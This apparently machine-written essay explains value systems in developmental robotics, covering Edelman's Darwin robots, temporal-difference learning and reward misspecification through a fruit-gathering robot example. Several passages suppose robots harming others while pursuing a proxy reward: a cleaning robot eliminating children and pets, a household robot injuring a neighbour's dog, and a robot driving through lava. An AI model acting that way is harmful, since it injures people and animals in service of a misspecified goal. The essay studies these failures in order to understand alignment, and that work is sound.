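# How an agent with innate values can judge outcomes its values were not designed for

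## What a value system is and what it has to judge

A developmental agent is a robot, program or animal that acquires its skills and knowledge through its own experience, without a task fixed in advance. Experience alone doesn't show which actions were worth repeating, so the agent starts with a value system, a part that marks some events as good or bad and so directs its learning. Evolution shaped the initial values of animals, and a designer writes those of a robot. These values suit a limited range of situations, and the agent may later meet outcomes outside that range. How it could judge such outcomes is a problem for both neuroscience and robotics.

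The field that builds these machines is developmental robotics. In *Developmental robotics*, Lungarella, Metta and colleagues (2003) explain that robots are used to test theories of child development, while findings about children help engineers build better robots. Yang (2023), in *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics*, describes the field's goal as lifelong, open-ended learning of new skills by machines with bodies.

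When a robot is built for one task, its designer knows what counts as success and can program that in directly. In the common arrangement described by Cos, Cañamero and colleagues (2013), an agent learning the shortest path to a goal receives a fixed number after each decision, such as a positive number when it reaches the target. A designer can't do this for a developmental agent, because nobody knows yet what it will be learning.

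In *Novelty and Reinforcement Learning in the Value System of Developmental Robots*, Huang and Weng describe a developmental program that specifies no task, so the robot builds its skills through live interaction. Their simulated robot could face in seven directions and had three actions: stay put, turn its neck 30 degrees left, or turn it 30 degrees right. In one run, a human trainer rewarded left turns and punished the other two actions, and the robot came to choose left most often. In another, the trainer rewarded right turns and punished staring, and the robot ended up turning right almost every time, although a moving toy lay straight ahead. The robot learned both habits with the same program, which fixed in advance the meaning of two buttons, "Good" and "Bad". So the designer of a developmental agent still decides in advance which events count as good, but not which tasks the agent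 will learn.

### Where the idea comes from

In *"Value Signals" and Adaptation*, Rohde and Di Paolo trace the term "value system" to the theory of neuronal group selection, which the biologist Gerald Edelman first proposed in 1978. Edelman started from two facts that he thought ruled out the view of the brain as a computer following instructions. The first is that brains of the same species differ in their fine wiring far more than any engineered machine could tolerate, yet the animals still come to behave in ways typical of their species. The second is that the world does not reach a newborn animal already divided into objects and events.

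Edelman's answer, summarised in *Neural Darwinism* (1993), was selection. As the brain develops, it forms a great variety of local circuits, which he called neuronal groups, each with hundreds to thousands of strongly interconnected neurons. Experience then strengthens some connections and weakens others, while continual two-way signalling between the brain's maps coordinates the results. The parallel with natural selection is deliberate, although the selected connections grow stronger instead of producing copies of themselves.

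Value signals provide a basis for selection by strengthening the connections that took part in behaviour that turned out well. In reaching, for example, an arm with several joints can bring the hand to the same spot in many ways, and the right commands depend on the arm's build, so a fixed programme of movements would suit few bodies. On Edelman's theory, an infant doesn't need such a programme. It moves its arm in varied ways, and some movement happens to bring the hand close to the target. The value system for reaching then switches on, and the connections that were active just before grow stronger, which makes similar movements more likely next time. The value system must be able to detect that the hand is near the target, but it doesn't need instructions for getting it there.

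Edelman and his colleagues built values into Darwin III, a simulated creature with one movable eye and a four-jointed arm. The arm at first strayed in many directions from its starting point, but after training it went to the target. The eye learned to follow objects under an even simpler value, "seeing is better than not seeing". The simulation implemented this value by strengthening recently active synapses whenever the centre of the retina received strong stimulation. No outside observer measured any error. Darwin III also came to divide 55 objects into two classes, by responding to some and not to others, although its values did not specify the classes.

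When the researchers removed the value networks, the creature's behaviour no longer converged on anything. Darwin IV, a simulated nervous system that steered a real wheeled robot, learned to sort blocks, but cutting its value circuits abolished the sorting. Edelman expected the result in Darwin III because he had designed the simulation so that the selective strengthening of connections depended on value. Its failure without value therefore confirms that the design worked as intended, but leaves open whether living brains learn in the same way.

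Much of the case for value systems in living brains rests on anatomy. Lungarella and colleagues identify value systems with the neuromodulatory systems. These are small clusters of neurons, including those that release dopamine and noradrenaline, whose fibres reach large parts of the brain. Their brief signals arrive over wide regions at once and bias large populations of neurons rather than particular cells. In *Value-dependent selection in the brain*, Friston, Tononi and colleagues (1994) consider these systems well suited to signalling value because they respond to cues that mattered in evolution and broadcast the response widely. Such a broadcast can convey little more than that something important has happened. Which connections change depends on which of them were recently active.

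In 1989 Donnett and Smithers drew on Edelman's theory to control a real robot arm, in what they believed to be the first use of selectionist ideas outside simulation. Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier later made value systems part of a general account of robot design in their book *Understanding Intelligence*. Rohde and Di Paolo quote them as saying that an autonomous robot needs "a means of 'judging' what is good for it and what is not". The robot has to score its own behaviour if no one else is there to do it.

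Huang and Weng give the programmer the role Edelman gave evolution, that of setting the initial values. They call the value system a robot has at "birth" its innate value system, and give the example of a sweet-taste sensor with a positive value and a pain sensor with a negative one. Their own robot was also rewarded for novelty. The innate value system develops further over the robot's life, and an event that meant nothing at the start can come to trigger it. This happened in Darwin V, a robot from Edelman's institute. According to Jeffrey Krichmar's history of the field, *Neurorobotics*, Darwin V could learn preferences and predict the value of objects.

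Architectures of this family have one mechanism that produces behaviour and another that judges it. Rohde and Di Paolo, who criticize this arrangement, point out that the judging mechanism is not supposed to change through its own judgments. Krichmar and Röhrbein (2015), in *Value and Reward Based Learning in Neurorobots*, call a value system "a basic assumption of what is good and bad for an agent", and "assumption" seems the right word because an assumption can be wrong.

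### Reward, forecast and standard

An imaginary fruit-gathering robot rolls about an orchard, picks things up and feeds them to a fuel cell that turns sugar into electricity. Its designer knows that sweet things in the orchard restore its energy, so the robot's only reward comes from a taste sensor, which gives 1 for anything sweet and 0 for anything else. Edelman (2007) describes a real robot with a sense of taste, Darwin VII, whose "taste" system measured how well a steel block in its gripper conducted electricity.

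Reward is the signal for what has just happened, in this example the 1 that arrives when a plum touches the sensor. Neurorobotics papers often call it the value signal. The value system's criterion is the rule that turns sensing into reward ("sweet counts as 1").

A value function is something else: a learned forecast of the reward still to come. A robot standing in front of a plum tree has tasted nothing yet, so its reward is 0, but if trees like this one have led to plums before, its forecast should be high. The standard way to learn such a forecast is the temporal-difference rule:

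V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation the robot has just left, such as standing at the tree, and s′ is the one it has moved into, such as holding a plum. V(s) and V(s′) are its current forecasts for the two situations, and r is the reward it received in moving from s to s′. The discount γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. When γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps further off counts for about a third as much.

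The sum r + γV(s′) is a new, better informed estimate of the value of s, because it replaces one step of guesswork with real experience. The expression in brackets is the difference between this estimate and the old forecast. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the robot corrects in one update, and the arrow means that the result replaces the old V(s).

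Suppose both forecasts start at 0, α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and each trip ends when the robot eats. On the first trip, eating the plum yields a reward of 1, and the forecast for holding a plum rises from 0 to 0.5. The forecast for standing at the tree stays at 0, because the plum forecast was still 0 when the robot picked the plum. On the second trip, the tree forecast rises to 0.225, which is half of 0.9 × 0.5. After many trips, the forecasts settle near 1 for the plum and 0.9 for the tree. The robot then has a reason to approach the tree before it tastes anything.

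Huang and Weng use a close relative of this rule, Q-learning, which keeps a separate forecast for each action in each situation. They say they need it because reward tends to arrive some time after the action that earned it, and because human trainers sometimes press the wrong button. Repeated updating helps with occasional slips, since later, correct presses pull the forecast back. The help is limited in their simulations, where a learning rate of 0.8 gives the newest estimate four times the weight of the old forecast. If a trainer pressed the wrong button every time, the method would fail at any learning rate, because the forecast would settle on the rewards the robot was getting and no error would remain for the rule to correct.

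We can call those presses wrong only by appealing to what the trainer wanted, which is separate from both the reward and the forecast. I will call this the standard, meaning whatever the criterion is supposed to track. For an animal the standard may be survival, for a robot the designer's intention, and for a more reflective agent perhaps its own considered aims. Friston and colleagues allow for a difference between criterion and standard when they separate the adaptive value of behaviour from the activity of the neural systems that may reflect it. Edelman likewise calls the particular values in Darwin III arbitrary, and says they correspond to the kind of characteristics that evolution favours because they contribute to fitness. Bringing a hand close to its target usually serves fitness, but a hand closing on a hot coal would set off the same signal.

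A value system's judgments can differ from the standard they are meant to serve because the system works from sensory input. In *Plasticity in value systems and its role in adaptive behavior*, Sporns (2001) says that salient sensory events trigger value systems. In the foraging robot, the trigger is a reading on the taste sensor. We can take the standard to be the designer's intention that the robot keep itself supplied with energy and in working order, which no sensor directly measures.

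The orchard is the robot's design environment, the range of situations for which the designer shaped the criterion. Whatever tastes sweet there also restores energy, so a robot that maximises sweetness does what its designer wanted, and its forecasts of sweetness are also forecasts of a full battery.

Suppose the robot now wanders into a scrapyard where coolant has leaked from an old engine. The coolant registers as sweet as a plum on the robot's sensor, but it contains nothing the fuel cell can use and slowly corrodes the cell. The robot drinks and receives a reward of 1. Over repeated visits, its forecast for the puddle climbs towards 1 by the same arithmetic as before. It is correct as a forecast, since the sweetness arrives each time as predicted. If the forecasts also covered rewards after the meal, the temporal-difference rule could in principle lower the puddle's forecast, but only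 because the robot later missed out on sweetness as its fuel cell failed. Once the robot had stopped for good, it could make no more updates.

The drink was a bad outcome by the designer's standard, but the robot has a reward of 1, an accurate forecast and no separate record of what the sweetness was for. What could it use to judge that the drink was bad?

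## Why a fixed value system leaves some outcomes undecided

The robot cannot use its value system to detect outcomes the system was not designed for, because its criterion turns every reading of the taste sensor into a reward and never returns "unknown". Forecasts of value have the same limitation. In *What if*, a paper on robots that set themselves new goals, Rolf and Crook point out that a value function lets an agent extrapolate to states it has never experienced, although the agent may not know what entirely novel behaviour is worth. An agent in an unfamiliar state therefore always has a number to act on, but that number may no longer reflect the standard its values were designed to serve.

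The argument that this leaves some outcomes undecided has four steps:

1. Evolution or a designer can fit a criterion only to the situations of the design environment.
2. Different criteria can fit those situations equally well and still give different rewards elsewhere.
3. Learning under one criterion improves the agent's forecast of that criterion's rewards. It yields no evidence on whether another criterion would have served the standard better.
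4. When the agent meets an outcome on which such criteria disagree, it receives a reward but has no means of telling whether the reward is right.

The argument doesn't apply to everything new, because many things that are new to an agent cause its criterion no trouble.

### Three kinds of novelty

Suppose the plums within the robot's reach run out. It bumps into a trunk by accident, a plum drops, and the robot eats it. The designer never thought of bumping the tree, but it is a new means to an outcome that the criterion already scores correctly, because this plum is as sweet and as full of sugar as any other. Within a few trips, the temporal-difference rule passes the plum's value back to the bump. Ordinary learning handles cases like this well. Darwin III's arm learned to reach its target in much the same way.

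Suppose the catalyst in the fuel cell wears out until the cell gets no energy from plums. When the robot eats a plum, the sensor still gives 1, as forecast. This is changed worth, where a familiar outcome no longer has the effect on the standard that it used to have. Because the reward stays the same, the robot can keep eating plums, and predicting the reward correctly, until its battery is flat.

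Biologists have measured something similar in spider mites. In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) put a laboratory population through ten generations of selection on which plant the mites chose to live on. The mites preferred cucumber to tomato at both the start and the end, but by the end this preference had become maladaptive, which Mortier and Bonte attribute to adaptation during the experiment. This is called an ecological trap, in which an animal prefers a habitat where it does worse than it would elsewhere.

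An unregistered outcome is one that matters by the standard but that the criterion does not sense. The corrosion in the fuel cell is an example, because a taste sensor cannot detect it. *Reward is not enough* (2022) gives another, in reply to the claim that a robot that maximised cleanliness would have to acquire language and social intelligence. Such a robot could also maximise cleanliness by permanently getting rid of the sources of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. A reward for cleanliness alone would not register the harm.

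Both problems can occur together in insects that breed in water. Some are drawn to surfaces that reflect polarised light, which for most of their history meant water. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*, a study of where midges lay their eggs, describes how roads and buildings now reflect such light more strongly than streams do. The insects lay their eggs there, and the eggs die. The cue no longer reliably indicates water, and the eggs die too late to affect the choice of where to lay them.

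Ordinary learning may not correct either problem. As with the coolant, it can help only if the harm lowers the agent's reward while the agent can still choose again. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* describes learning as a possible escape from ecological traps, but notes that some traps give an animal only one chance to respond in its life cycle.

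### What the orchard leaves open

The second step of the argument needs a demonstration, since it isn't obvious that two criteria could fit a whole orchard and still part ways at a puddle. Suppose the reward that the designer would have wanted has this form:

reward = w1·sweet + w2·energy

Here "sweet" is 1 if an object tastes sweet and 0 otherwise, "energy" is 1 if the object restores the robot's energy and 0 otherwise, and w1 and w2 are the weights on these two features. The designer wants a reward of 1 for a plum and 0 for a stone.

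In the orchard the two features are always both 1 or both 0. A stone has neither, so its reward is 0 whatever the weights are. A plum has both, so its reward requires only that w1 + w2 = 1, and every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the orchard. Outside the orchard these pairs give different rewards. Coolant has sweet 1 and energy 0, while a starchy chestnut that the cell could break down into sugar has sweet 0 and energy 1.

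| w1 | w2 | Plum | Stone | Coolant | Chestnut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The robot's actual criterion is the top row. A robot with the bottom row would behave identically among the plum trees but would ignore the puddle. In general, the reward for coolant is w1, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1 if neither weight is negative. The reward for a plum is also w1 once the catalyst has worn out, because the plum is then sweet and useless too.

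More plums don't help determine the individual weights, because each one gives the same equation, w1 + w2 = 1. If the measurements are noisy, extra plums improve the estimate of the sum of the weights but give no information about the difference between them. A preference for simple criteria doesn't help either, since "reward sweetness" and "reward energy" are equally simple.

The orchard fixes the sum of the weights on sweetness and energy, but it doesn't constrain a weight on damage. If the reward has a third term, w3·damage, where "damage" is 1 if the object harms the robot and 0 otherwise, then w3 is always multiplied by 0 in the orchard, because nothing there harms the robot. A weight of −10, which would make the robot flee the puddle, fits the orchard exactly as well as a weight of 0 or +10. The reward for the corrosive coolant, w1 + w3, could therefore be any number.

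*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes simulations of both gaps. A designer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass, and tests it in a world of 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The robot then works in a world that also has lava on 5 per cent of its surface. In one version the robot has an indicator for lava, but the test world had no lava, so any weight on that indicator would have produced the same behaviour there. The designer's reward includes no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally drives straight through the lava.

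Another version reproduces the split between sweetness and energy. Two sensors give matching readings of the terrain during the design phase, but a lava cell later registers as grass on one and as the target on the other. The literal robot may head for the lava if it is closer than the real target.

A more realistic version has no lava indicator. In one of its conditions, the software classifies each patch of ground as dirt, grass or target before computing the reward. The classifier has no category for lava, so it gives each patch of lava one of those three labels, and the reward depends on that label. If there is enough lava, there is a fair chance that the classifier labels some of it as target.

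The simulations confirm that these gaps can ruin a robot whose reward passed every test, but they don't show how often real environments contain them, because the researchers placed the lava themselves and chose how the sensors would disagree. As a remedy, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wanted.

### Why more experience under the same reward does not help

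Living longer may not help the robot find out about the puddle. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward can differ from the true reward, which is their term for the standard put into numbers. An ordinary learner finds out the reward of a situation only by being in it. Everitt and colleagues call such situations self-observing. If one of them yields a falsely high reward, the agent never receives anything that contradicts it. The robot has this problem because all its evidence about the puddle comes from a taste sensor dipped in the puddle.

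The paper also proves a theorem about the most general case. Any world in which true rewards lie between 0 and 1 has a mirror image, where each true reward r becomes 1 − r. The link between true and observed reward also changes, so that the agent observes exactly what it did before. For example, if a plum is truly worth 1 and coolant 0 in the original world, those values are swapped in the mirror world, but the taste sensor gives 1 for both substances in both worlds.

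An agent that observes the same things in both worlds acts the same way in both, so gaining reward in one means losing it in the other. Over 100 steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 100, so an agent that collects 80 in the first collects 20 in the second. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew which world it was in. By the theorem, if every combination of true and observed reward is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

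Everitt and colleagues call this unsurprising, because if every combination is allowed, the agent can't learn what is true from what it observes. Nobody thinks plums might secretly be worthless in a world otherwise like ours. So the theorem mainly shows that an agent needs some assumption about how its reward relates to the standard.

Their next result is more troubling because it holds even under several reasonable assumptions that favor the agent. Only a few situations give false rewards, the agent can always get from one place to another, and high true rewards are plentiful. The agent also uses observed reward only as evidence of the true reward. Even so, they construct cases in which its average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of situations whose rewards aren't guaranteed to be true. With ten such situations, that is 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. Knowing that a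 few of its rewards are false doesn't help the agent, because it can't find out which ones.

The difficulty disappears if the agent can learn about one situation while it is in another. It must do this either from a situation where its information is certainly reliable, or from enough situations that the reliable ones outnumber the faulty ones. For example, a robot that finds a puddle of coolant sweet can learn from a mechanic back in the workshop that coolant is bad for it, and the puddle's sweetness does not affect that evidence.

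### Specific and general criteria

A designer who foresaw the coolant could write a better criterion to deal with it, but writing criteria that cover more outcomes runs into what Pfeifer and Scheier, quoted by Rohde and Di Paolo, call a "trade-off between specificity and generality of value systems". A very specific value system leaves the agent little flexibility, while a very general one doesn't constrain its behaviour enough.

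A very specific criterion, such as one that gave 1 only for a ripe plum of the local variety, would keep the robot away from the coolant, but also from pears, chestnuts and every other food it could live on. At the other extreme, the designer could give the robot 1 for every moment it is in working order. That criterion would be correct in any environment, since it is close to the standard itself, but it would hardly teach the robot anything. The reward would be the same whether the robot ate, slept or drove in circles, and would change only when it broke down. Sweetness was a useful criterion because it is more specific than "in working order" and the robot tastes it long before the battery is empty, but for the same reason it can be wrong.

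Huang and Weng's robot avoided the trade-off between a general criterion and useful guidance because a trainer did the judging, using "Good" and "Bad" buttons. The robot's criterion was general enough for the trainer to teach it either of two opposite habits, and the trainer supplied the guidance.

A designer might also keep the specific criterion and add rules as dangers come to light. *Reward is not enough* predicts that the rules will multiply, since a robot that can do more needs more constraints. Rolf and Crook expect a growing set of rules to become harder to keep consistent. They add that writing rules for every circumstance in which a robot might set itself a new goal would amount to listing all its goals in advance, which a developmental agent is supposed to do without. It is also hard to write a rule about things for which the agent has not yet formed a concept.

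Rolf and Crook acknowledge that no example can prove an outcome was impossible to foresee, because whoever gives the example has just foreseen it. The case for unforeseeable outcomes therefore rests on plausibility, and it gets stronger the longer the agent operates and the farther it travels.

### If the criterion learns, what judges its learning?

The designer could let the robot revise its criterion instead of writing a better one. If sweetness stops tracking energy, the robot should revise the rule that sweet counts as 1. But it could revise the rule in many ways, so it needs some standard for judging which revision is an improvement.

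Suppose a second criterion checks the battery an hour after each meal and lowers the reward for any taste that left the battery empty. It would soon lower the reward for the taste of coolant, but not for that of a sugary liquid that filled the battery and slowly corroded the cell, because the second criterion was also designed for a particular environment. If the second criterion is to learn as well, a third must judge its learning, and so on without end.

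Extra layers are still useful, since each can catch some of the errors of the one before. The psychologist Donald Campbell described living things as stacks of such layers. According to the Principia Cybernetica Web, he held that organisms first try things blindly and the environment eliminates the bad trials, and that what they retain then acts as a "vicarious selector", which screens new trials before the environment does. A taste that makes an animal spit out a bitter berry would be an example, because the animal rejects the berry before any poison can harm it. The selectors can also vary and undergo selection themselves, which produces a nested hierarchy.

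A stack of value systems, each keeping the one below it in order, has to end somewhere. Rohde and Di Paolo reject ending it with a "magic master value system" that keeps the others in order. They describe this kind of move using developmental psychologist Julie Rutkowska's phrase "buck passing to evolution". The candidates for a stopping point are survival, selection, people and the agent's own coherence.

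One advantage of survival is that an organism's parts already work towards something like it. Elżanowski argues that an organism's terminal value, the one its other values serve, cannot be justified by a further value and does not need to be. Instead, we need to explain how a system with that value came to exist. This ends the chain of justifications for a biologist who wants to know why organisms behave as they do. But Elżanowski's terminal value is self-replication, and an animal may shorten its life in order to breed, so survival can't simply take its place. A designer who wants baskets of fruit also doesn't have to accept the robot's survival as the final standard for judging outcomes.

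Selection is attractive because it needs no judge. Dennett (1974), in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, argues that psychology must not explain intelligence by putting "clever homunculi" in control of the nervous system, since each homunculus would itself need explaining. He takes natural selection as the model of a theory that meets this demand, because it produces well-adapted creatures without anyone inspecting them.

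That explains how a criterion could arise without a designer, but the criterion could still be wrong about a new case. *Evolution Within the Body* stresses that selection adapts organisms to past environments and doesn't guarantee that they will suit present or future ones. *The Organization of Knowledge* (2022) also objects that Campbell never explains what makes an inner stand-in stand for anything, and looks for the answer in how the stand-in regulates the organism's behaviour and internal state. If that is correct, a history of selection isn't enough even to determine what the taste for sweetness was supposed to track.

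People can answer questions about cases the designer never considered, such as whether coolant is good to drink, but somebody has to decide which of their actions count as answers and how to interpret them. A post on the forum LessWrong, *other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, says that the assumptions in a value-learning system determine which values it learns, and that programmers who "correct" such a system are often injecting their own preferences. Correcting the system therefore passes the problem on to the programmers, whose choices may at least be easier to debate.

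Finally, the agent might settle the matter by its own judgment. *Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) describes a fully autonomous agent as one that can change its goals, with its values controlling the change. *Value systematization* suggests that values themselves might develop as an agent looks for new concepts that cover its old values and simplify them, much as a good theory unifies scattered beliefs. Coherence of this kind runs into the problem of the two weights again. A robot that liked plums and disliked stones could reduce these attitudes to a love of sweetness or a love of energy, both of them coherent, but only one would keep it out of the puddle. The essay's full title acknowledges that values can become both coherent and misaligned.

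Each of these is a possible place to stop, but each needs a justification from outside the value system, because the system's own judgments are in doubt.

### Favourable by whose standard?

So far the standard has been the designer's wish that the robot should keep itself supplied and in working order. Suppose now that the orchard belongs to a grower who sells plums, and the robot eats the last one on the tree. The outcome is favourable for the robot's energy supply but not for the grower's income. Perfect measurements of sugar, damage and market prices would not resolve this disagreement, because both verdicts rest on the same facts.

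In Rolf and Crook's household example, a robot notices that the neighbours' barking dog annoys its owner and decides to make the owner happy by silencing the dog, perhaps injuring or killing it. The plan works if the standard is quiet in the owner's living room, but the neighbours and anyone else who cares about the dog would apply a different standard. Rolf and Crook worry that ethical rules written in advance may reflect the designers' preferences more than those of the people who have to live with the robot, especially when it is used among groups whose expectations the designers never considered.

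Whether an outcome is favourable therefore depends on the standard used to judge it. The choice of standard rarely matters in the design environment, where the standards tend to agree. When plums were plentiful, the robot's meals made little difference to the grower, and nobody needed to decide whether the robot was there to serve itself, its designer or the grower. In a shortage their interests diverge, just as sweetness and energy no longer went together in the scrapyard. The designer then has to choose whose interests the robot should serve, and the robot could not have made that choice by learning more about plums.

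### Where a fixed criterion is enough

A fixed criterion can judge new outcomes correctly if it measures the standard directly. If meters for the cell's output and condition replaced the taste sensor, a suitably weighted criterion would score the coolant badly as soon as corrosion began, even if nobody had considered coolant. But the criterion must measure the whole standard. With only an energy meter, it would reject liquids that taste sweet but supply no energy, and accept liquids that power the robot while corroding it. Battery charge is easy to measure and wear takes some effort, but no instrument measures what the designer would have wanted on reflection.

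A proxy such as sweetness is also sufficient wherever the correlation it relies on still holds. The robot could do well in a pear orchard it has never seen, because pears are both sweet and nourishing. Although Rohde and Di Paolo criticize rigid value structures, they accept that one can work where the conditions the agent's ancestors lived under still hold. They also accept that engineers can control an experiment tightly enough to keep a value signal's meaning fixed.

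Animals can rely on proxies most of the time. *Maladaptive Habitat Selection of a Migratory Passerine Bird in a Human-Modified Landscape* explains that birds choosing a nest site often can't assess how many young they will raise there, so they use cues such as vegetation, food and the presence of other birds. The same paper notes strong support for the assumption that animals judge habitats accurately. Many of the known failures come from rapid, human-caused changes. *The evolution of personality disorders* mentions seabirds that eat floating plastic in preference to fish, and the human craving for fat and carbohydrates, which once led people to game and fruit and now leads them to fast food. These cases show that proxies can fail, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often, because biologists have looked hardest where they expected failures.

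A criterion that assigns the wrong reward may still lead to the right choice. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, coolant earns 0.5, though by the designer's standard its reward should be negative. The robot still chooses a plum over a puddle of coolant when the two are side by side. If each trip ends with one meal and the discount γ is 0.9, it chooses the puddle only when the plum is at least seven steps farther away, because 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, which is less than the coolant's 0.5.

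An agent can also learn to avoid a harmful substance that its innate values don't mark as bad, provided it senses the harm soon enough. Garcia (1981) recounts an experiment in which rats drank sweet water accompanied by light and noise, and received either a shock to the feet or a dose of X-rays that made them ill. The researchers then tested the sweet taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been made ill avoided the sweet water, although rats ordinarily like sweet things. Their innate values didn't have to mark that water as bad, because feeling ill was already bad and the rats learned to associate the taste with it. A robot with a corrosion sensor could learn to avoid coolant in the same way.

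By contrast, the shocks put the rats off the bright, noisy water but not off the sweet water, although a shock to the feet is as plainly unpleasant as an illness. So the rats learned to avoid a taste only when the harm they sensed was of a kind they were prepared to connect with a taste.

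## Extending innate value by association

The simplest proposal for extending innate value relies on the kind of learning that made the rats averse to sweet water. The innate criterion stays the same, but the agent learns from experience to associate the criterion's signal with events it used to be indifferent to.

This proposal is attractive because nobody has to foresee those events. The designer of the fruit-gathering robot can't know whether plums will turn up beside a red gate or behind a humming pump, but the robot can come to value the gate or the hum if it learns that plums follow. The proposal also avoids the endless chain of judges, because the agent never revises the rule that sweet counts as 1. Everything it comes to value gets that value, directly or through other events, from something the innate criterion marked.

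### How a neutral event acquires value

Innate value needs only fixed connections from certain sensors to the neurons that signal value. The signal then changes connections elsewhere in the brain. Friston and colleagues explored what happens when the signal also changes the connections that lead into the value system.

Suppose a light comes on shortly before food arrives. The food activates the value system, and the value signal strengthens whichever connections were recently active, including those from light-sensitive neurons to the value system. After enough repetitions, the light can activate the value system without food. The light has then acquired value and can strengthen further connections as the food did.

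Friston and colleagues tried this in a simulated nervous system that had to learn foveation, turning the eye until an object's image falls on the centre of the retina. The model learned to do this through value signals, and it performed better when the connections into the value system could also change.

They also expect acquired value to matter for learning sequences of behaviour. In a long sequence, the innate reward arrives only after the last step, which may be too late to strengthen the connections that produced the first. A cue that has acquired value can strengthen them sooner, much as the temporal-difference rule passed value back from the plum to the tree.

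### A robot that learned the value of stripes

Sporns and his colleagues studied acquired value in a real robot, Darwin V. A later robot from the same institute, Darwin VII, had changeable connections of the same kind. Edelman (2007) describes Darwin VII in *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* as having a mobile base, a camera, two microphones and a gripper. It roamed an enclosure with a black floor and walls, where researchers had scattered 6-centimetre metal cubes. Some cubes had stripes on top and others had white blobs.

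The robot's sense of taste rated strong electrical conduction as good and weak conduction as bad. The researchers made the striped blocks conduct well and the blob-marked blocks conduct badly, and each kind gave off its own tone. The pairing was arbitrary, since the robot's innate values did not favour stripes over blobs.

Its simulated brain had about 20,000 neuronal units and 450,000 connections. Units in the first visual maps responded to blobs, short horizontal lines or short vertical lines. These maps fed a higher visual area through connections that changed with activity, so the pattern that a striped block produced there depended on the robot's earlier encounters with striped blocks.

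The robot's taste sensors had fixed connections to the motor areas, which made it approach or retreat, and to the value system. The higher visual area and a matching auditory area also connected to the motor areas and the value system, but experience could change these connections. Each taste set off a value signal that altered them. The sight of a block could then trigger approach or retreat through the motor areas, and could also trigger its own value signal through the value system, which is acquired value.

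At first only taste was strong enough to trigger either movement, and the robot picked up good and bad blocks equally often. Edelman reports results for seven "subjects", which shared one body and overall anatomy but differed in their histories and random initial wiring. After ten encounters with each kind of block, the group responded correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. The trained robots still gripped striped blocks, but backed away from blob-marked ones without tasting them. Recordings from the simulated brain also show a positive value response to a striped block before the robot gripped it.

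So the sight of stripes did acquire value, but we can't tell from the success rate how much this helped. The connections from vision to the motor areas were changing at the same time, and value signals from taste alone might have been enough to train them. A cleaner test would use a task in which the innate signal never rewards the right response.

Friston and colleagues' model learned to discriminate between sounds although it received no direct reward for doing so, and even when the task brought slight punishment. The positive value had to come from a cue that had acquired it earlier. As with Darwin III, the modellers had built in the mechanism, so the simulation shows only that acquired value is sufficient for this kind of learning.

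### Secondary reinforcement in animals

Psychologists call the corresponding effect in animals secondary or conditioned reinforcement. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes the standard experiment. Rats see a cue shortly before they receive food. They then get a lever that produces the cue but no food, and they press it repeatedly.

Rigoli also proposes four ways a neutral event could acquire value. Cues for food or for the absence of an expected pain should become attractive, while cues for pain or for the absence of expected food should become unpleasant. The evidence that cues for pain become unpleasant includes rats that avoided pressing a lever when it produced a cue they had learned to connect with electric shock. If the whole scheme holds, a few innate signals can give value to many neutral events. For example, a robot with innate values only for taste and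 damage could come to value a safe path on which nothing innately good ever happens.

Animals can also pass value from one learned cue to another. In second-order conditioning, for example, an animal first learns that a light comes before food. A tone is then played before the light, with no food, and the animal begins to respond to the tone as well. *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning* (Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues, 2022) lists fruit flies, goldfish, pigeons, rabbits, monkeys and humans among the species in which researchers have found this or closely related learning. Four pairings of the two cues are enough when the cue learned first signals a shock. Successful experiments with food have used 40 pairings in rats and 100 in pigeons.

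The animals may respond to the cues because they value them, or only because they expect food. *Preconditioned cues have no value* describes experiments that help to separate these explanations. Rats received two sucrose pellets after one cue, 12 times a day for four days. The researchers then presented a second cue before the first, without pellets. The rats later pressed a lever to obtain the second cue, although pellets had never directly followed it. When the researchers instead paired the two cues before the training with pellets, the rats did not work for the second cue.

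Yet a cue trained in that reversed order can still make an animal expect food. Gostolupce and colleagues report that animals respond to such a cue, and respond less if the food has lost its value. So a cue doesn't seem to become worth working for just because it makes an animal expect food. The mechanism Friston and colleagues proposed can explain why the order matters. A cue acquires value only if something activates the value system around the time the cue occurs, and the first cue could not activate that system until it had come before pellets.

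There are limits to how value spreads along such chains. If the second cue keeps appearing with the first and no food or shock follows, animals respond less to the second cue. In one experiment with rats, a hundred pairings turned the second cue into a signal that the outcome would not come. This strengthens the case for association, since a cue can lose its acquired value when it never leads to anything innately valued.

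### When the taste stops and when only the food changes

The temporal-difference rule shows which changes association can follow. Suppose a striped object gives a reward of 1 whenever it tastes good, the learning rate α is 0.5, and nothing follows the tasting. With no later situation to forecast, the rule reduces to

V ← V + 0.5(r − V)

where V is the value of the stripe and r is the reward. Each encounter moves V halfway from its old value to the latest reward. Darwin VII changed its connections by a more complicated rule, but the simple version is enough to compare two changes that might follow the third encounter. In one, the good taste stops. In the other, the taste persists but the food loses its nutritional worth.

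| Encounter | Value if the taste stops | Value if only the nutrition is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | 0.9375 |
| 5 | 0.219 | 0.969 |

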